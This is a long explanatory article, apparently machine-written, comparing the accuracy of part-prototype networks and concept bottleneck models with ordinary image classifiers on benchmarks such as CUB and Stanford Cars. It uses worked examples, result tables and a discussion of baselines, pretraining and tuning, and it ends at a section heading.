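# How much accuracy prototype networks and concept bottleneck models give up on images and sound

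## What are these models, and what does an accuracy gap measure?

Part-prototype networks and concept bottleneck models are two families of classifiers for images and sounds. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label using millions of learned numbers that a person can't interpret individually. Part-prototype networks keep most of this computation but base the label on comparisons between parts of the input and parts of training examples, so a user can see which parts resembled each other. Concept bottleneck models base the label on a list of named attributes. Either restriction might reduce accuracy, and researchers have been measuring by how much since about 2018.

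### One photograph, three classifiers

Suppose the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow, a small brown bird, and the list has 200 species on it.

An ordinary network starts from the pixel values, about 150,000 numbers for a common image size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. The *backbone*, by far the largest part of the network, turns these into *features*, a smaller set of numbers that vary with such things as edges, textures and shapes. In the bird classifiers that Chen, Li and colleagues built for *This Looks Like That* (2018), the features form a 7 by 7 grid, and each cell holds between 128 and 512 numbers for one region of the photograph. An ordinary network typically averages each feature over the grid, multiplies it by a learned weight for each species, and outputs the species with the highest total. Reading the weights does very little to explain the result,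 because nobody can say what a given feature stands for.

A part-prototype network replaces this last step. In training it learns *prototypes*, which are feature vectors that each stand for a part of a bird and are shown to the user as patches of training photographs. For a new picture, the network finds the grid cell that best matches each prototype and computes how similar the two are. It then predicts the species from a weighted sum of these similarities. In an illustration by Chen and colleagues, the bird's head scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The user's explanation is a set of these matches, each pairing a patch of the new picture with a training patch and giving their similarity score.

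A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first uses the features to compute *concept scores*, one for each attribute on a human-readable list, such as brown wing, cone-shaped beak or striped crown. A second classifier, usually a simple one, then computes the species from these scores alone. The scores can be continuous ("soft") or rounded to present or absent ("hard"). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and stressed that a user can correct the scores, which is called an *intervention*. If a birdwatcher notices that the beak score is wrong and overwrites it, the second classifier computes the species again. In their medical example, a radiologist realises that a supposed bone spur on a knee X-ray is an artefact of the image and changes the bone spur score.

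Prototypes have no names, so the user has to judge what two patches have in common. Concept bottleneck models use named concepts, but someone has to supply the names. A concept's score can also carry information about the species that the name doesn't describe, a problem known as concept leakage.

For a task like this, most researchers start with a backbone already trained on a large general collection of images (*pretraining*). They then either continue adjusting its weights on the bird pictures (*fine-tuning*) or leave them frozen. The simplest classifier for a frozen backbone is a *linear probe*, a single layer of weights that maps features directly to labels. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the probe as a diagnostic tool. When a linear classifier is attached to a layer, its accuracy shows how far the network has separated the classes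 by that point. Separation increased steadily with depth, which helps explain why people usually take features from layers near the end of the network.

Applying these models to sound requires first converting each recording into a *spectrogram*, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing the energy at each point. Backbones built for photographs can process this image, and a prototype is then a short stretch of sound within a band of frequencies.

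### Why people want to inspect a prediction

High accuracy on test data does not show what a model relies on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a chest X-ray network whose developers found that it was picking up the word "portable" in the image. The word identifies the type of X-ray machine and has no medical content. Such a network can do well on images from familiar equipment but lose much of its accuracy when a hospital buys a new machine.

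Users also want to act on what they find. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe intelligence analysts who receive recommendations full of false alarms and must decide which to pursue. They expect such users to ask, among other things, when the system fails and how to correct an error. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) add that concept bottleneck models can help with debugging. If a model labels a living room as a bedroom, a developer can check whether it wrongly detected a bed or detected everything correctly but weighed it badly, since the two faults need different repairs.

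### Must readability cost accuracy?

Gunning and Aha faced this question at the start of their programme, which the US Department of Defense's research agency launched in 2017. They wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, since deep networks are often the most accurate models and the least explainable, while the reverse is true of decision trees. They illustrated this with a graph they called notional.

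The expectation had some historical support. Koh and colleagues recount that researchers had built concept-based classifiers for faces and animals by 2009, and that networks trained directly from pixels to labels soon overtook them.

A concept bottleneck also loses accuracy because of its structure, unless its concepts hold all the information about the label that the image holds. Knab and colleagues place this condition at the core of the trade-off. If two sparrow species share every attribute on the list, the second classifier can only guess between them, even with perfect hard scores and even if the photograph shows a difference that the list omits. Adding concepts helps, but a list of a thousand attributes is too long for a person to read.

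Rudin called it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She pointed out that an earlier version of the DARPA graph was not based on data and had no units on its axes, and she questioned whether it was fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also described a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about it, which let them improve the predictions by much more than changing the algorithm could. A benchmark with a fixed dataset doesn't measure that benefit.

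Rudin then makes a more technical argument about what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models that come within a small margin of the best accuracy on a given dataset. Because data are finite, many different models can fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains functions that simpler functions can approximate closely, and so probably contains a model that a person can read. Rudin offers this as a reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, but says they may be hard to find.

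For photographs the argument is thinner. Her strongest cases involve data whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of arrests, and a pixel means nothing by itself. The Rashomon argument concerns what exists; it does not guarantee that the readable member of the set works by bird parts or by named attributes, or that training will arrive at it. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define in vision, that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise to construct, and that prototype networks are harder to train than ordinary ones. She nevertheless puts them forward as her example for vision. (She is a co-author of *This Looks Like That*.)

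The two positions barely contradict each other. Gunning and Aha qualify their claim with "often" and "seems", and Rudin says only "not necessarily", so a result on one dataset, whether a large gap or none, would not refute either. The disagreement has continued since those papers. In May 2026 Knab and colleagues still listed the trade-off among the central challenges for concept bottleneck models, while *OPAL*, published that August, argues that its prototype method does not give up performance for interpretability. Only measurement can show how much accuracy a given design loses on a given task.

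### Two ways to state the difference

The *accuracy gap* is the unconstrained network's accuracy minus the interpretable model's accuracy, in percentage points. A negative gap means the interpretable model did better. In an unconstrained network, the final classifier can use any feature of the backbone.

The *relative excess error* compares mistakes instead. Divide the interpretable model's error rate by the unconstrained network's error rate and subtract one. Two invented cases show how the measures can disagree:

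| | Unconstrained network | Interpretable model | Accuracy gap | Relative excess error | Extra mistakes per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | 90% | 88% | 2 points | 12/10 − 1 = 20% | 20 |
| Easier task | 96% | 95% | 1 point | 5/4 − 1 = 25% | 10 |

The gap is half as large on the easier task as on the harder one, but the relative excess error is higher. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the gap is the more useful measure because it directly gives the number of additional mistakes. The relative excess error is more useful for judging what share of the achievable performance the readable design fails to deliver.

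Relative excess error is the gap divided by the unconstrained network's error rate. As backbones improve, that error rate falls, so the ratio rises unless the gap shrinks proportionally. Gaps that have narrowed over the years may therefore mean that interpretable models are catching up, or only that all models now score close to 100% on the benchmark. When accuracy is that high, the ratio can depend on very few images. If the unconstrained network scores 99.5%, a gap of half a point doubles the errors, and on a small test set half a point can be a handful of images.

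### Compared with what?

Both measures need an unconstrained network to subtract from or divide by, and authors choose it in three ways.

One possible baseline is the same network without prototypes or concepts, trained end to end, meaning that all its weights are adjusted together. Koh and colleagues call this the standard model, and Chen and colleagues call it the "analogous non-interpretable counterpart". It comes closest to isolating the effect of the restriction, but there is more than one way to build it. Koh and colleagues' standard model was trained without the concepts but kept the narrow layer that would have held them. Ordinary networks have no such layer, so the team also trained a version without it, to check that the layer was not lowering the baseline's accuracy.

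Newer concept models, which tend to keep the backbone frozen, are usually compared with a linear probe on the same backbone. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) defines the accuracy gap this way. The comparison measures what is lost between the features and the label, but not how much fine-tuning could have improved the features, so the probe tends to be easier to match than a fine-tuned model.

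The last comparator is the best published model for the dataset. This gap measures how much accuracy one gives up by choosing the interpretable system over the best one available. It also includes the effect of everything else that differs between the models, such as a larger backbone, more pretraining data or sharper images. Chen and colleagues trained on photographs cropped to the bird, an advantage that a rival working from the full picture would lack. They also combined several of their networks for the comparison with the best-performing deep models, after using a single network for the comparison with its non-interpretable counterpart.

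Suppose, with invented figures again, that a concept bottleneck model labels 80% of test birds correctly. A linear probe on its backbone reaches 82%, the same network trained end to end reaches 86%, and the best published model reaches 92%. The gap is then 2, 6 or 12 points, and the relative excess error is 11%, 43% or 150%. A paper could truthfully report any of these, so a gap means very little without its comparator. Mismatched training can even make the gap negative. A fine-tuned interpretable model may beat a probe on a frozen backbone simply because fine-tuning helped, in which case the negative gap is not evidence that making the model interpretable preserved its accuracy.

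### The image datasets

Four collections of photographs recur in these comparisons.

Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB) is a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes how online workers labelled every image with 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour. These labels make CUB well suited to testing concept bottleneck models. Some of the species, including many sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even to expert birdwatchers.

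*3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization* (Krause, Stark and colleagues, 2013) introduced Stanford Cars and described it as 16,185 photographs of 197 types of car. The version in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, has 196 classes, typically a make, model and year, with 8,144 training images and 8,041 test images. At 90% accuracy, a test set of that size gives a standard error of about a third of a percentage point, so a gap of a few tenths of a point is weak evidence on its own.

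*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version of ImageNet with 1,000 object classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

Places365 contains images of scenes such as bedrooms and canyons. Its standard version, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) describe in *Places*, has 365 categories and 1,803,460 training images.

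ImageNet is both a benchmark and the dataset used to pretrain many backbones. Caltech warns on its CUB page that some of the bird photographs are also in ImageNet, so a pretrained backbone may already have been trained on images from the CUB test set. The overlap can inflate the accuracy of both the interpretable model and its comparator if they share that backbone. If their backbones differ, it may inflate only one model's accuracy, and the gap then partly reflects which backbone was pretrained on test images.

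## How does a part-prototype network classify, and how close does it come to an ordinary network?

ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues built to identify birds and cars, was the first part-prototype network to become widely known, and most later ones keep its structure. Researchers have since applied the idea to vision transformers and, with AudioProtoPNet, to bird recordings. The results in this section come from convolutional backbones, which compute features by sliding small filters across the image. "Ordinary network" here means the same kind of backbone, fine-tuned with a standard classifier instead of prototypes.

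### From feature map to species

ProtoPNet starts from the backbone's 7 by 7 grid of features. Two extra layers recombine the numbers within each cell and map them to values between 0 and 1. A prototype has as many numbers as one cell, so the network can compare the two directly. Chen and colleagues gave each species 10 prototypes, for a total of 2,000 on CUB.

For each prototype *p* and each cell *z*, the network computes the squared distance ‖z − p‖². It subtracts the two lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them up. It then converts the distance into a similarity:

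similarity = log [ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

The small positive constant ε prevents division by zero. A perfect match gives the highest possible similarity, log(1/ε). As the distance grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. The curve is steepest near a perfect match, so small differences between close matches change the similarity a lot.

Each prototype has 49 similarities, one per cell. *Max-pooling* keeps only the largest as the prototype's score, so the score reflects how strongly the part appears anywhere in the picture. A final linear layer computes a weighted sum of the scores for each species, and the softmax function converts these sums into probabilities.

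An invented example illustrates the whole calculation. It uses a 2 by 2 grid with two features per cell, and two species, A and B, each with a head prototype and a wing prototype. The backbone produces (0.9, 0.2) for the top left cell, (0.4, 0.8) for the top right, (0.1, 0.1) for the bottom left and (0.2, 0.3) for the bottom right. The constant ε is 0.0001.

| Prototype | Its features | Best-matching cell | Squared distance | Similarity |
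|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, head | (0.9, 0.3) | top left | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| A, wing | (0.4, 0.6) | top right | 0.04 | 3.256 |
| B, head | (0.6, 0.2) | top left | 0.09 | 2.493 |
| B, wing | (0.1, 0.9) | top right | 0.10 | 2.397 |

In the first row, the squared distance is (0.9 − 0.9)² + (0.2 − 0.3)² = 0.01, and the similarity is log(1.01/0.0101) = log 100 = 4.605. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, species A scores 7.861 and species B scores 4.890. Softmax converts these scores to a probability of about 95% for A.

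The real network works the same way with more terms. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker matches one of the species' head prototypes with a similarity of 6.499. Multiplying this by the prototype's weight of 1.180 adds 7.669 to the red-bellied woodpecker's total. A wing prototype adds 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950. The totals are 32.736 for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

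### Three losses and a projection

Training has three stages, which can repeat. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together while it holds the last layer fixed. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species, so a bird that resembles the wrong species' prototypes loses score for the right one. The quantity to minimise is

cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost,

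where λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the last two terms.

*Cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classifiers, is small when the network gives the correct species a high probability. The *cluster cost* takes, for each training image, the smallest squared distance between any of its cells and any prototype of its own species, and averages this over all images. If the invented bird belongs to species A, its share is 0.01. Minimising the cluster cost pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its species. The *separation cost* does the same calculation with the other species' prototypes and negates the result, which gives −0.09 for the invented bird. Minimising it pushes each image away from those prototypes.

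After the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that need not correspond to any picture. The second stage, *projection*, replaces it with the features of the nearest patch among the training images of its species. The network can then show the user a patch from a real photograph, though that patch may not explain the prediction. The third stage retrains only the last layer, with a penalty that drives the −0.5 weights towards zero, so the final model relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B".

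Projection can lower accuracy because it moves prototypes away from the positions learned in training. Suppose the nearest real patch to species A's head prototype has the features (0.8, 0.3). After projection, the prototype's squared distance to the bird's head doubles to 0.02, the similarity falls from 4.605 to 3.927, and the probability of species A drops from 95% to 91%. The network still predicts species A, but projection might change a closer prediction.

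Chen and colleagues proved that projection preserves some correct predictions. If projection moves the prototypes only slightly, relative to their distance from the image's own patches, the correct species' score can fall by at most *m* log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)), and no other species' score can rise by more than that. *m* is the number of prototypes per species, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much movement the theorem allows. A correct prediction therefore stands if its lead is at least twice the bound. With 10 prototypes per species, the required lead is between 13.9 and 16.2. The red-bellied woodpecker led by 15.85, so even that fairly clear case is near the edge of the guarantee. The theorem also assumes last-layer weights of exactly 1 and 0, while the first stage of training uses −0.5 in place of 0.

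How much accuracy projection removes seems to depend on when it happens. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, warn that projection can lower accuracy early in training and that the effect settles down later. They therefore continue training until three projections in a row bring no improvement, instead of stopping at the first drop. At the end of training, the drop in accuracy can be negligible. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, replaced their prototypes with real patches only once, after training, when the prototypes were already very close to real patches. The accuracy of their bird classifier went from 82.192% to 82.199%.

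### ProtoPNet beside the same backbones without prototypes

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks on six backbones from the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families. All the backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, and both kinds of network trained on the same augmented set of bird photographs, cropped to the bird.

Cropping requires someone to draw a box around every bird, including those in the test set. In *Deformable ProtoPNet*, Donnelly, Barnett and Chen (2021) later retrained ProtoPNet on full photographs and compared it with ordinary networks. The table gives both comparisons on CUB, with accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

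| Backbone | Ordinary, cropped | ProtoPNet, cropped | Gap | Ordinary, full | ProtoPNet, full | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | −1.5 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 0.6 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | −2.9 | 71.3 | 72.6 | −1.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | 3.1 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | 3.5 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 0.3 | 78.2 | 74.0 | 4.2 |
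| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 2.1 | 80.0 | 75.4 | 4.6 |

Chen and colleagues accurately called the results on cropped images comparable, with a loss of at most 3.5 points. The average loss is 0.8 points, but ProtoPNet beats the ordinary network on both VGG backbones, the oldest and weakest of the six, and loses on the other four. With the best backbone for each, the ordinary network reaches 82.3% accuracy and ProtoPNet reaches 80.2%, a gap of 2.1 points. On ResNet-152, ProtoPNet makes 19% more mistakes than the ordinary network.

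On full photographs, the average gap rises to 2.8 points, because without the crop the ordinary networks lose 3.4 points on average and ProtoPNet loses 5.4. This may be because a bird that fills only a small part of the picture covers few of the 49 grid cells, and one cell may hold half the bird instead of a beak or a wing bar. The change in the gap is only approximate, since the two halves of the table come from separate studies whose training recipes may differ. The ProtoPNet figures look reliable, because Chen and colleagues also trained three single ProtoPNets on full images and got 72.7% with VGG-19, 74.4% with DenseNet-121 and 75.7% with DenseNet-161, all within half a point of the later results.

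The split between backbones also appears in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025), which combines images with genetic data in prototype networks. ProtoPNet's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the individual classes) was 2.3 points higher than the ordinary network's on VGG-16 and 0.7 higher on ResNet-50, but 3.5 lower on DenseNet-161. One possible explanation is that ProtoPNet's additional layers and losses help a weak backbone more than the prototype constraint hurts it. None of these studies tests this directly, which would require an ordinary network with the same extra layers.

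Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet's accuracy on Stanford Cars differs from that of its ordinary counterparts by at most 3 points. Nauta and colleagues report 86.1% accuracy for the single ResNet-34 version of ProtoPNet.

Stanford Dogs, a collection of photographs of dog breeds, was harder for ProtoPNet. Donnelly and colleagues tested it there with three backbones, and it trailed the ordinary network by 3.7 points on VGG-19 (73.6% against 77.3%), 6.8 on DenseNet-161 (77.3% against 84.1%) and 9.0 on ResNet-152 (76.2% against 85.2%), where it made 61% more mistakes. Two of the three researchers, Barnett and Chen, had also helped create ProtoPNet, so unfamiliarity with the design is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

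### Ensembles

The highest ProtoPNet scores come from *ensembles*, which add up the outputs of several separately trained networks. On cropped CUB images, an ensemble of three ProtoPNets with different backbones reached 84.8%, compared with 80.2% for the best single network in it. On full images, another ensemble of three reached 80.8%, compared with 75.7% for its best single network. On Stanford Cars, an ensemble of three reached 91.4%.

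Chen and colleagues compared these ensembles with the best published deep models and described the ensembles as on par with some of them. Of those models, B-CNN, which has no built-in explanations, scored 85.1% on CUB with cropping and 84.1% on full images. MA-CNN, which highlights the parts of the picture it attends to, scored 86.5% on full images, 5.7 points more than the full-image ensemble. On Stanford Cars, B-CNN scored 91.3% and MA-CNN 92.8%.

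An ensemble usually improves any kind of network, but the comparison includes no ensemble of the ordinary backbones, so these scores are weak evidence of how much accuracy prototypes give up. Chen and colleagues argue correctly that the combined model keeps the same readable form, since it is still a weighted sum of similarities, but with three networks a reader has 6,000 prototypes to examine for the 200 species.

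### What the successors changed

Nauta and colleagues tackled the number of prototypes first. Their *ProtoTree* arranges the prototypes in a binary decision tree. At each fork, the network finds the image patch closest to that fork's prototype and computes exp(−distance), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. This is the probability of going right, where the prototype counts as present; the rest is the probability of going left. Each leaf holds a set of species probabilities, and the prediction is their average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. Training needs only a cross-entropy loss, without cluster or separation terms.

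After uninformative branches are pruned, a ProtoTree for CUB has about 200 prototypes, a tenth as many as ProtoPNet. A user can also follow only the most probable path through the tree, which passes about eight prototypes on average. Accuracy is then 82.19%, against 82.20% for the full tree. A tree with 128 leaves has too few for the 200 species, so its accuracy falls to 42%.

A single ProtoTree averaged 82.2% on CUB over five runs, which Nauta and colleagues compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet used cropped test images and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet. ProtoTree used full test images, which made its task harder, but it also had a larger backbone, a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. When Donnelly and colleagues gave ProtoPNet an iNaturalist ResNet-50 and full images, it reached 81.1%, which removes most of ProtoTree's three-point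 advantage. On Stanford Cars, where both models were pretrained on ImageNet, ProtoTree scored 86.6% and ProtoPNet, again with the smaller backbone, scored 86.1%.

Nauta and colleagues concluded that their work "questions the existence of an accuracy-interpretability trade-off". Their evidence comes mainly from ensembles of five ProtoTrees, which scored 87.2% on CUB and 91.5% on Stanford Cars, compared with 87.5% and 93.8% for the best uninterpretable models in their comparison. A single ProtoTree scored 5.3 and 7.2 points lower than those models, and on Stanford Cars it made more than twice as many mistakes. Nauta and colleagues did not train an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison, so some of the gap may come from design differences unrelated to prototypes.

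*TesNet* kept ProtoPNet's layout but measured similarity with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. As Donnelly and colleagues describe it, TesNet also added losses that make the prototypes within a class point in perpendicular directions, so that they capture different things, and that keep the classes apart. They list ensembles of three TesNets at 86.2% accuracy on cropped CUB images and 83.5% on full ones, compared with 84.8% and 81.1% for the corresponding ProtoPNet ensembles.

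Donnelly and colleagues built *Deformable ProtoPNet* on TesNet. Each prototype consists of four or nine small parts that can shift relative to one another, so a prototype learned from a perched bird might still fit one stretching its neck. The network predicts the shifts from the image and adds up the cosine similarities of the parts at their new positions. It also uses a finer 14 by 14 grid and a *margin*, which makes training harder by exaggerating the similarity between each image and the prototypes of the wrong species.

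With four-part prototypes, this model beat the ordinary network on all seven backbones tested on full CUB images. The lead was 4.7 to 4.8 points on the VGG backbones and 0.4 to 1.2 points on ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and the two DenseNets. With nine-part prototypes, it fell slightly behind on ResNet-152 and both DenseNets. On Stanford Dogs with ResNet-152, it finished 1.3 points ahead of the ordinary network, whereas ProtoPNet trailed by nine points.

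Letting the parts move made a large difference only for nine-part prototypes on VGG backbones, where it raised VGG-16's accuracy from 67.9% to 73.8%. With four-part prototypes, the fixed and deformable versions scored within half a point of each other on every backbone, and both reached 86.4% on ResNet-50.

Two further designs let species share prototypes. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) describes both and compares them with ProtoPNet. In one of them, *ProtoPool*, each class has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns a prototype from a common pool to each slot. ProtoPool also scores each prototype by its highest similarity in the image minus its average similarity, rather than by the highest alone, which favours prototypes that respond to one spot over those that respond everywhere.

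*PIP-Net* treats each feature of the backbone as a prototype instead of using separate prototype vectors, and it forces every cell to activate mostly one prototype. In training, the network sees two altered versions of the same picture, for instance with different colours, and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype. The weights in its last layer can't be negative, so the presence of a part can only raise a species' score. PIP-Net needs no projection because it has no separate vectors to tie to real patches.

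### Pretraining

The headline CUB scores seem to show steady progress, but the backbone changed along with the design.

| Model | Backbone | Pretraining | Test images | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | ImageNet | cropped | 79.2% | 84.8% (three, mixed backbones) |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | full | 81.1% | – |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | full | 82.2% | 87.2% (five) |
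| Deformable ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | iNaturalist | full | 86.4% | 87.8% (five) |

Pretraining on iNaturalist's wildlife images instead of ImageNet seems to add roughly seven to ten points on this benchmark, more than any change to the prototypes themselves. In the results of Donnelly and colleagues, ProtoPNets pretrained on ImageNet scored 72.4% on full images with ResNet-34 and 74.3% with ResNet-152. The iNaturalist version scored 81.1% with ResNet-50, which is between those two in depth. Deformable ProtoPNet scored 76.8% and 79.6% with the ImageNet backbones and 86.4% with the iNaturalist one.

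This matters for the most striking gap in Donnelly and colleagues' results, where Deformable ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 beats the ordinary ResNet-50 by 7.7 points. They do not specify how they pretrained the ordinary network, but its accuracy of 78.7% falls between those of the ordinary ResNet-34 (76.0%) and ResNet-152 (79.2%), both pretrained on ImageNet. It was very probably pretrained on ImageNet too, in which case the 7.7 points mostly reflect the benefit of pretraining on wildlife photographs. The gaps of 0.4 to 1.2 points on the ResNets and DenseNets pretrained on ImageNet are better evidence of how prototypes affect accuracy.

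### One protocol for three models

Schlinge and colleagues removed many of these differences by training ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net under the same conditions. Each model used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and a 7 by 7 grid, with cropped images for CUB and Stanford Cars. To avoid tuning on the test set, they set aside 30% of each dataset for testing and divided the rest four ways into training and validation images. They ran 50 tuning trials for each model on each dataset. They also used NICO, a set of animal photographs, which they split so that the test images had different backgrounds from the training images.

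| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 70.2 ± 1.3 | 82.6 ± 1.1 | 90.0 ± 1.3 |
| ProtoPool | 67.3 ± 0.2 | 83.3 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.9 |
| PIP-Net | 74.0 ± 0.6 | 85.8 ± 0.3 | 91.4 ± 0.3 |

PIP-Net scored highest on all three, beating ProtoPNet by 3.8 points on birds and 1.4 on NICO. It also scored highest on a fourth task, listing the visible attributes of animals. Its bird score seems repeatable, since *ProtoMask* (2025) lists PIP-Net at 74.4% on CUB. The best version of ProtoMask's own method, which uses image segmentation to guide its prototypes, reached 73.0%. ProtoPool was slightly ahead of ProtoPNet on cars and nearly three points behind on birds, though it used only 205 prototypes for birds, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000.

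The absolute scores are low. ProtoPNet's 70.2% on cropped birds is nine points below what Chen and colleagues reported with the smaller ResNet-34. The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap, because each run trained on 52.5% of the photographs, about the same share as in the original work. Schlinge and colleagues had expected a drop. They changed the image augmentation and the initial weights of the last layer, fixed the number of training rounds for all models and shrank PIP-Net's grid from its original 28 by 28, to test whether the models stay interpretable under conditions that don't suit them. The study is useful for ranking the three models under the same conditions, and it shows how easily a prototype network loses several points when its training setup changes. It doesn't include an ordinary network, so it can't show how much less accurate the models are than one.

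Schlinge and colleagues also tested ProtoPNet's optional pruning step, which removes prototypes that seem to represent background. Accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and they infer that the removed prototypes had helped the network classify. The standard deviations were 1.3 and 1.8 points, so the drop could easily be noise.

### Tuning

If the recipe matters this much, better recipes may explain some of the successors' gains. Willard and colleagues investigated this with *ProtoPNeXt*, a framework for combining parts of different prototype networks and tuning them all in the same way. They compared three versions on full CUB images: the original ProtoPNet with its Euclidean distance, the same network with cosine similarity, and a version with cosine similarity and deformable prototypes. For each version and backbone, an automated search had 12 days of graphics processor time to find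 good settings, such as learning rates, loss weights and the number of prototypes per species. The Bayesian search used the results of earlier runs to choose which settings to try next, and evaluated them on a tenth of the training images, held back for validation.

Cosine similarity beat Euclidean distance on all six backbones. The first cosine models in each search, before tuning had taken effect, already outperformed the best Euclidean model the search found. This suggests the similarity measure matters more than the tuning. Deformable prototypes did not consistently help within the same budget, although they have more settings to tune and might have improved with a longer search.

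The original design reached 87.0% with rigid prototypes, cosine similarity and an iNaturalist ResNet-50. This was the best accuracy for a single prototype network on full CUB images at the time. Willard and colleagues chose the model with the highest test score, on the grounds that earlier papers had no separate validation images either. The model with the highest validation score got 86.4% on the test set, the same as Deformable ProtoPNet. That 0.6-point difference is small, because CUB has 5,794 test photographs and an accuracy near 86% therefore has a standard error of roughly 0.45 points. On DenseNet-121, however, choosing on the test set inflated the result by 2.1 points, which is larger than many of the accuracy gaps discussed here.

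The next table compares the honestly selected models with the ordinary networks for the five backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Accuracy gaps are in brackets.

| Backbone | Ordinary | Deformable ProtoPNet | ProtoPNet with cosine similarity and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 75.7 (−4.8) | 74.2 (−3.3) |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 76.0 (−4.7) | 74.1 (−2.8) |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 76.8 (−0.8) | 74.4 (1.6) |
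| DenseNet-121 | 78.2 | 79.0 (−0.8) | 75.5 (2.7) |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.0 | 81.2 (−1.2) | 80.7 (−0.7) |

Averaged over these five backbones, the original ProtoPNet trailed by 2.3 points. With the new similarity measure and the search, it led by 0.5. That lead comes entirely from the VGG backbones; on the other three, it still trailed by 1.2 points, down from 4.1. Deformable ProtoPNet looks better throughout, but it had no validation images, so its figures may be inflated by the same kind of selection that added as much as two points for Willard and colleagues.

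The search could also improve the prototypes. In a second round, Willard and colleagues optimised accuracy multiplied by a prototype score, which averages three measures: how few prototypes the model uses, whether each one keeps responding to the same body part, and whether it withstands noise in the image. On ResNet-50 the prototype score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100 while accuracy slipped from 86.4% to 86.2%. Across six combinations of backbone and prototype type, accuracy changed by between −1.5 and +1.3 points. Many models in the search were equally accurate and differed widely in prototype quality. This is what Rudin's Rashomon argument predicts, at least among prototype networks and as far as those three measures capture quality. (Rudin is a co-author of this study too.)

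The ordinary networks never got a comparable search. Willard and colleagues list the same accuracies for them as Donnelly and colleagues did three years earlier, so the 12 days of computing went only to the prototype networks. Ordinary networks are usually trained in a simple way. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024), for example, trains ordinary VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models on CUB with a single loss, a standard schedule and mirror-image copies as the only augmentation. It calls this "significantly simpler" than training prototype networks, which involves freezing and releasing layers in turn, using several learning rates and adding special losses.

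Ordinary networks take less effort, since they come within a few points of the best prototype models with almost no tuning. Where prototype networks lead by about one point, that lead could vanish if someone spent even a day tuning the ordinary ResNet or DenseNet. On full bird photographs with ImageNet pretraining, the evidence is consistent with a well-tuned prototype network being anywhere from about as accurate as an ordinary one to a few points worse. The original ProtoPNet, trained as published, is about four points behind on every backbone except VGG.

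## Do the prototypes show what the network actually uses?

Near-equal accuracy matters little if the explanation is wrong. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the training images. The design guarantees the first two but not the third, which several groups have tested.

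### From a grid cell to a patch of the photograph

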